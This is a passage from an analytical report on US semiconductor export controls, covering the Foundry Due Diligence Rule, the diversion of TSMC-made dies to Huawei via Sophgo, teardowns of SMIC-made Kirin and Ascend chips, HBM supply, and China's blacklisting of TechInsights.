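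On 8 April 2025, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more as a result of the Commerce Department's inquiry. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $500 million of wafers would give a maximum of about $1 billion. This is consistent with the Reuters figure, though the two figures may not be independent. In August 2026, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential".

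### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

US controls on AI chips depend mainly on performance, which a foundry can't easily measure before the chip exists, so foundries had to rely largely on their customers' specifications. In October 2023, BIS had added a warning sign that a foundry should investigate if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

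BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, explained why this was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limits. A customer can also order a die just below that count and have another company package it into something more powerful. A foundry that ships bare dies may never see the memory.

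The rule, published on 16 January 2025, reversed the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made at the 16nm or 14nm node and below, as well as any with non-planar transistors, such as those built on fins. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The customer's assurance alone cannot overcome the presumption, but any of the following can:

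- **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also accepted "authorised" designers based in Taiwan or a listed group of mostly allied countries, provided that they had no parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo and supplied information for the foundry's reports.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries and Macau, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
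- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 named packaging and testing companies makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The limit applies to the total number of transistors in the package, so a designer cannot avoid it by splitting a large processor into several small dies.

Foundries also have to vet authorised designers with a standard form. It covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it matches a name on the US screening lists, and whether there are suspicious signs, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. The foundry must resolve any worrying answer before it proceeds. Every quarter it reports to BIS which chips it sold to these designers and how many.

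BIS defines the approximate transistor count of a die as

transistor density of the process × area of the die.

Even a low density for the 7nm generation, 73 million transistors per mm², gives the 910B die

73 million × 665 ≈ 48.5 billion transistors.

This is well above the limit of 30 billion transistors, but slightly below the old warning level of 50 billion. A density of 97 million transistors per mm² gives about 64.5 billion. Neither TSMC nor an approved packager could therefore have given the required attestation. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been an approved or authorised designer. TSMC would therefore have had to apply for a licence whatever Sophgo told it about the chip's performance.

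In a companion rule, BIS added 16 organisations to the Entity List, including Sophgo. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. A listing is easy to evade by founding another company, so the presumption matters more. The presumption is weaker against a front company in Taiwan or an allied country that conceals its Chinese owners. Such a company might pass as an authorised designer, and catching it would then depend entirely on the form and on how carefully the foundry checks the answers.

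The rule's background section mentions neither TechInsights nor Sophgo. BIS said the rule responded to companies that had asked for clearer guidance, and that it had reached its conclusions "over the past year", so some of the work may have preceded the teardown. But it also wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical". Moolenaar, a Republican, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both attribute the rule directly to Huawei's use of an intermediary. Their account is credible because the rule closely fits the case. TechInsights' finding probably shaped the rule, even if BIS would eventually have tightened its guidance anyway.

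### The AI Diffusion Rule and the letters of 2026

The new rule presumed that certain chips were restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued the same week. This became a legal problem in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

Suppose a designer in Malaysia secretly belongs to a Chinese company and orders a large 7nm die from TSMC. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule still classifies the die as an AI chip. But if nobody enforces the worldwide requirement, TSMC may conclude that exports to Malaysia need no licence. The export would still need one because of the Chinese parent, but TSMC does not know about the parent, so the outcome again depends on the designer's honesty.

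An order under Sophgo's own name would still have needed a licence. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries abroad. The gap therefore concerned front companies outside China with hidden owners, and warnings about a repeat of the Sophgo affair were accurate only for orders placed through such companies.

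Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a letter to BIS on 17 July 2026 that the administration had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it effective. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would violate the controls, but according to Warren he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. She asked for BIS's correspondence with foundries and the foundries' quarterly reports.

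In August, Moolenaar said it was ambiguous whether the rule still applied. To his knowledge, TSMC and other foundries were still following it, and many in the industry assumed it remained in force. He worried that a company could adopt the looser reading or use it as a defence against enforcement. He asked BIS either to publish clarifying guidance or to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries.

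Neither letter documented a new diversion through the gap. Warren cited press reporting that the gap "may be allowing" chips to reach Beijing, and Moolenaar asked whether BIS had found any cases. The legal argument was sound, but there was little public evidence that anyone had exploited the gap.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. Most of the rule concerns Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, a separate dispute from how Huawei obtained its dies. Chinese companies could rent computing power from AI chips in foreign data centres because BIS had held since 2009 that cloud access was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Exporters now need a licence if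 they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to such companies.

To address the Sophgo problem, BIS reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and that the location of a designer's ultimate parent can also matter. BIS also extended the licence requirement for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which restricts sales of finished chips to those countries and makes it harder to set up a front there to order new ones.

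The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, as Moolenaar had suggested, but BIS's summary does not mention the separate worldwide requirement he wanted in its place. A front company in a country without a licence requirement may therefore remain a weak point. BIS's press release (BIS, 2026) mentions only remote access, not foundries, so it is hard to tell how much weight officials gave the Sophgo affair this time.

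The effect on orders was immediate. TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless customers got US licences, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). These customers can generally still use 28nm and 40nm processes, but without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. TSMC said only that it would comply with the regulations. Samsung reportedly also suspended some shipments.

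Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7nm process until the rule took effect. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, but the earlier limit would have allowed them. At 97 million transistors per mm², a die of up to about 309 mm² has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That is less than half the size of the 910B die, but still large enough for a useful AI chip.

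The main objection to the new rule is that it covers too many chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that the 16nm and 14nm nodes are about a decade old and that the restrictions threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars. BIS had acknowledged in 2025 that the presumption could cover a "substantial number of low-risk transactions", and had created the transistor-count routes partly to allow them. It had also said that a chip was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip if an approved packager had confirmed that its transistor count was below the limit. Closing those routes to many designers therefore gives BIS more control over small AI chips, but it also requires licences for many ordinary products.

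In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) reported fears in South Korea that the cut to the approved-packager route would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. They had used the route to quickly process orders from designers in third countries.

Compliance costs were already an issue under the 2025 rule. BIS argued that the burden would be minimal because only a few foundries would have to report, but the US trade group SIA (2025) devoted part of its formal comments to questions about the foundry provisions. Approving designers also took longer than planned. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorised designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. The November rule is already in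 force, but companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

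## Later Huawei chips, foreign memory and China's blacklisting of TechInsights, 2024 to 2026

After October 2024, Huawei could no longer get AI dies from TSMC through Sophgo, but it still had a large stock of them and could get chips from SMIC. TechInsights examined products from both sources. Its phone teardowns tracked SMIC's process, which advanced by one generation in two years. Its 2025 teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI processor, found logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Six days after the press reported that finding, China blacklisted TechInsights.

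### Three phone processors

Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra, a 2024 phone, had a new processor, the Kirin 9010. Sohail reports in *Huawei’s Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced* that TechInsights found SMIC had made it on the same 7nm process as the Kirin 9000S. Sohail also cites tests in which the 9010 was slower than Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Plus Gen 1 and used 30% more power.

The Mate 70 series, due at the end of the year, was rumoured to use a 5nm "Kirin 9100". TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* reports that the phone instead contained a Kirin 9020, made on N+2 with the same minimum feature sizes as before and a rearranged layout. It was the second time in a year that a teardown had disproved a claim of a Chinese 5nm chip, after the laptop processor in January.

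The process finally changed with the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, identified the new process as N+3 and called it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology" and referred to the process's "rapid maturity". The first description is more reliable because it is based on measured dimensions. The later article gives no evidence of maturity, and a TechInsights analyst expected N+3 to have serious yield problems.

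Ahmad and Wagner later published measurements of the size of the step. The N+2 gate and metal pitches in this table are calculated from the percentage reductions they reported.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Tightest metal pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |

If the cells are otherwise alike, the gain in density from N+2 to N+3 is

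(63 × 252) / (57 × 228) ≈ 1.22,

or about 22%. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could reach 137.8 million transistors per mm², which they consider on par with TSMC's N5. At 113.4 million, N+3 is about 18% short of that. TSMC was already making the Kirin 9000 for Huawei on its 5nm process in 2020, so SMIC was still behind that density five years later.

This pace fits the view that the controls slowed SMIC without stopping it, and suggests that each step is getting harder. Double patterning is enough for wires 40 nm apart, but those at 32.5 nm need quadruple patterning, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the next process to need it on more layers. The phones' performance is a less direct measure of SMIC because it also depends on Huawei's designs. Still, the gap with Apple is large. Apple's low-power core delivers 20% more integer performance at 1 watt than the fastest core in Huawei's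 9030 does at 4.5 watts.

The phone chips are weak evidence about yield. The 9020 and 9030 dies are both about 140 mm², almost a third larger than the Kirin 9000S die. Huawei would have had little reason to enlarge the die if most of the chips came out defective, so yields on N+2 had probably become tolerable by late 2024. But the price of a flagship phone can cover the cost of many defective chips.

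Estimates of production volume come from other sources. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. These figures are for wafers the factories could process, not working chips. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies them closely, future teardowns may identify a chip's process with confidence but not the factory that made it.

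### The Ascend 910C's dies and memory

On 25 August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received an Ascend 910C and released its first analyses to some subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the results public on 3 October. TechInsights had concluded that TSMC made the dies. It had also found HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another.

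The TSMC dies were not very surprising, since a 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package. News accounts disagreed about when the dies were made. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* dated them to before September 2020, when TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, while SemiWiki treated October 2024 as the manufacturing date.

TSMC most likely made the dies after the 2020 cut-off and no later than October 2024. In the statement Bloomberg quoted, TSMC said that the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die", and that it had since halted production. October 2024 is thus the date of the earlier teardown, and the die must have been made by then. The 2020 cut-off applied to TSMC's direct sales to Huawei, whereas these dies very probably came from the Sophgo orders. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired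 two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates Huawei's acquisition of them to 2024.

The memory was the more useful discovery. SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it had "ceased all transactions with Huawei" after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said that it complied with US rules and had no business relationship with the entities named in them. Both statements can be true even though Huawei had the memory, because neither company addressed resale by its other customers.

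Patel and colleagues describe such a route for Samsung. They estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China, 7 million of them in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls, and the date companies had to comply. They say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Samsung's sales to those customers could have been legal at the time. The teardown cannot show whether the memory in Huawei's processors came this way.

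Memory limits the output of AI processors because a large AI model's parameters do not fit on the logic die. The processor has to fetch them repeatedly, and ordinary memory delivers them too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast enough because thousands of short wires connect it to the logic die beside it. A manufacturer without HBM can't finish its AI processors, even if it has plenty of logic dies.

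Patel and colleagues reckon that 13 million stacks would suffice for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. Ignoring losses in packaging, the number of 910Cs that Huawei can build is

the smaller of (logic dies / 2) and (HBM stacks / 8).

The 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis believes Huawei obtained from TSMC would make 1.45 million processors, slightly fewer than the memory allows. SMIC could make more dies, but China had no comparable source of new HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 processors.

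### The H200 dispute and the Ascend 950

In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI processor from the generation before Blackwell. Moolenaar objected in a 12 December letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

The letter quotes a Bloomberg report on the case for the sales. White House officials had found that CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system built from Ascend processors, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. They had also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. If Huawei can soon supply Chinese customers anyway, the United States would lose sales and influence by keeping Nvidia out, and would gain little.

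Moolenaar answered that CloudMatrix needs 384 chips to beat a system with 72, and that the total computing power a country can produce matters more than the speed of one system. He cited the 910C teardown and wrote that the available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". He added that with the foreign supply cut off, it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all".

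The teardown supports the first half of this argument much better than the second. It showed that Huawei's most advertised AI processor was poor evidence of what Chinese factories could do. But TechInsights had examined only a few samples, and Bloomberg wrote only that "at least some" of Huawei's processors used the foreign parts. Patel and colleagues, from a firm whose work Moolenaar cites elsewhere in the letter, had reported in September that SMIC was also making 910C dies, and they expected it to make enough for a million processors that year. That estimate may be too high, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "or even at all".

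Moolenaar also praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for the diverted dies, but his footnote cites only the report of a possible fine. Notebookcheck made a similar mistake when it wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion.

The officials had made a forecast for 2026, which dies made by 2024 could not refute. The letter came after the approval, and Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 15 January on the evidence behind that decision.

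The research group Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI processor for 2026, to depend far more on SMIC, with compute dies made on N+3. Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 mm² with two of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield. A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, compared with 80 of the larger. Under the simple yield model, about 19 of the small dies and 3 of the large ones would work at 0.5 defects per cm², compared with 96 and 41 at 0.1 defects per cm². The smaller die therefore helps Huawei proportionally more when SMIC's defect rate is higher.

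Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same compute die but different memory. The 950DT uses HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph seems to show the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage of running a model that needs less memory bandwidth. A teardown could quickly show which memory the chip uses.

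Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend processors:

| Processor | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these figures, the White House estimate of a few million 910Cs was far too high. Epoch AI puts the computing power of Huawei's whole output at under 4% of Nvidia's, which supports Moolenaar's point about totals. But his doubt that China could make such processors at all looks mistaken, because two thirds of the units in the table could use Chinese memory and SMIC would have made most of their logic. The dispute is now about how many processors SMIC and CXMT can supply, which teardowns cannot show.

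### The Chinese listing of 9 October 2025

China's Commerce Ministry added fourteen foreign organisations to its unreliable entity list on 9 October 2025, less than a week after the Bloomberg story. Most were American defence companies, including AeroVironment, BAE Systems' US arm and the drone-defence firm Dedrone by Axon. The list also included the intelligence firm Recorded Future and the Halifax International Security Forum. TechInsights came last, along with its subsidiaries in Europe, Asia and the United States. The text reprinted by the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau lists several companies of Strategy Analytics, a market research firm TechInsights bought in 2022.

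Listed organisations may not trade with China or make new investments there. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), people and organisations in China also may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information.

The ministry gave its reasons for the group as a whole: military and technological cooperation with Taiwan, malicious statements about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not mention a particular teardown. The charge of helping foreign governments fits TechInsights best, and Bloomberg's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) presented the listing in those terms.

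The 910C story may have prompted the decision, but the timing may also have been tied to a meeting that Presidents Xi and Trump planned for the end of the month. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Ji and Ma, in *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs*, that Beijing's move could be a way to gain leverage before the meeting. On the day it blacklisted TechInsights, China also announced export controls on rare earths, lithium batteries, graphite anode materials and other goods. One of these measures set out for the first time how China would apply such controls outside its borders, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). TechInsights had been publishing unwelcome findings about Huawei for two years, so officials could have decided to blacklist it well before October and waited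 for a useful moment.

The truce that followed did not lift the restrictions on TechInsights. According to the law firm Pillsbury, China agreed to suspend its 9 October export controls for a year, but the unreliable entity list was separate from those controls. Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) reported that the ministry would lift the measures it had announced on 4 March against some US companies and extend its suspension of the 4 April measures. These changes did not cover the October listings. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a tracker of trade measures, still shows the TechInsights restrictions as in force, with no revocation date.

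TechInsights continued its work on Huawei after the listing. Two months later, in December 2025, it published two reports on the Kirin 9030 and the Mate 80 Pro Max. Its 2026 *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* went much further, reconstructing how SMIC builds the chip and the complete set of lithography masks. The phone went on sale after the listing, so this large project was new work.

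Phone teardowns are an easy test of the listing's effect, however, since anyone can buy a phone and carry it across a border. The listing could do more harm to work on Ascend processors, which TechInsights must get from someone with access to a data centre or its suppliers. TechInsights received the 910C before October 2025, so that teardown doesn't show that it can still obtain such hardware. The listing could also hurt its market research, because analysts who estimate shipments need Chinese companies to talk to them.

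### Other laboratories

China cannot suppress this kind of evidence by blacklisting one company, because others can do the same work. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first public report from its new Oregon laboratory, an analysis of the Kirin 9030 by Ahmad and Wagner. The report agrees with TechInsights on the main findings, that SMIC made the chip on its N+3 process and that N+3 is denser than N+2 but does not match the leading 5nm processes. This agreement makes the findings more credible because SemiAnalysis competes with TechInsights, accuses it of underinvesting in equipment, and would have gained by finding an error in its work.

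The two laboratories differ on where the improvement came from. TechInsights saw little change in fin pitch, gate pitch or the basic shape of the transistors, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch 9.5% tighter than on N+2, which accounts for about half of the density gain. Both laboratories consider the tighter wiring important. Without TechInsights' full measurements, outsiders cannot tell whether the two got different numbers or only disagree about what counts as a small change.

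Huawei's next flagship processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went into the Mate 90 Pro Max in autumn 2026. Huawei claimed a 55% increase in transistor density on the same process node, according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026). Huawei attributed the gain to LogicFolding, its name for splitting a circuit between stacked dies.

Geekerwan, a video channel that reviews electronics, provided the first detailed public look inside the Kirin 9050 Pro by having a laboratory slice it open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the chip contains two dies bonded face to face through their copper wiring. The upper die, made on the N+3 process, does most of the computing. The lower die, made on N+2, holds caches and input and output circuits. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die, and the space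 around them takes up 8% of its usable area. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

Stacking two dies can explain Huawei's figure without a finer process. If N+3 reaches 113.4 million transistors per mm² and N+2 about 93 million, the pair could in theory hold 206 million per mm² of the chip's footprint. That is 82% more than N+3 alone, well above the claimed gain of 55%. Ahmad and Wagner had warned in June that Huawei's densities for stacked chips are not comparable with those of a foundry process, because Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but the area only once.

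It is less clear how much logic Huawei has folded. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, stresses that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits, which makes the chip resemble the stacked-cache processors AMD already sells. Bùi acknowledges the resemblance but points out that each major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, for example, most execution units are in the upper die, with their caches directly beneath. Downing and Bùi describe the same structure and disagree mainly over whether it deserves the name LogicFolding.

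Bùi also rates N+2 as roughly equal to TSMC's N6, but Ahmad and Wagner's laboratory measurements, which are better evidence, show that only N+3 reached that level. Bùi and SemiAnalysis are not wholly independent sources, because Bùi relies on a die photograph by an enthusiast known as Kurnal, who also supplied the Kirin 9020 picture that SemiAnalysis used for its comparison. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend AI processor with stacked logic (LogicFolding) in 2030.
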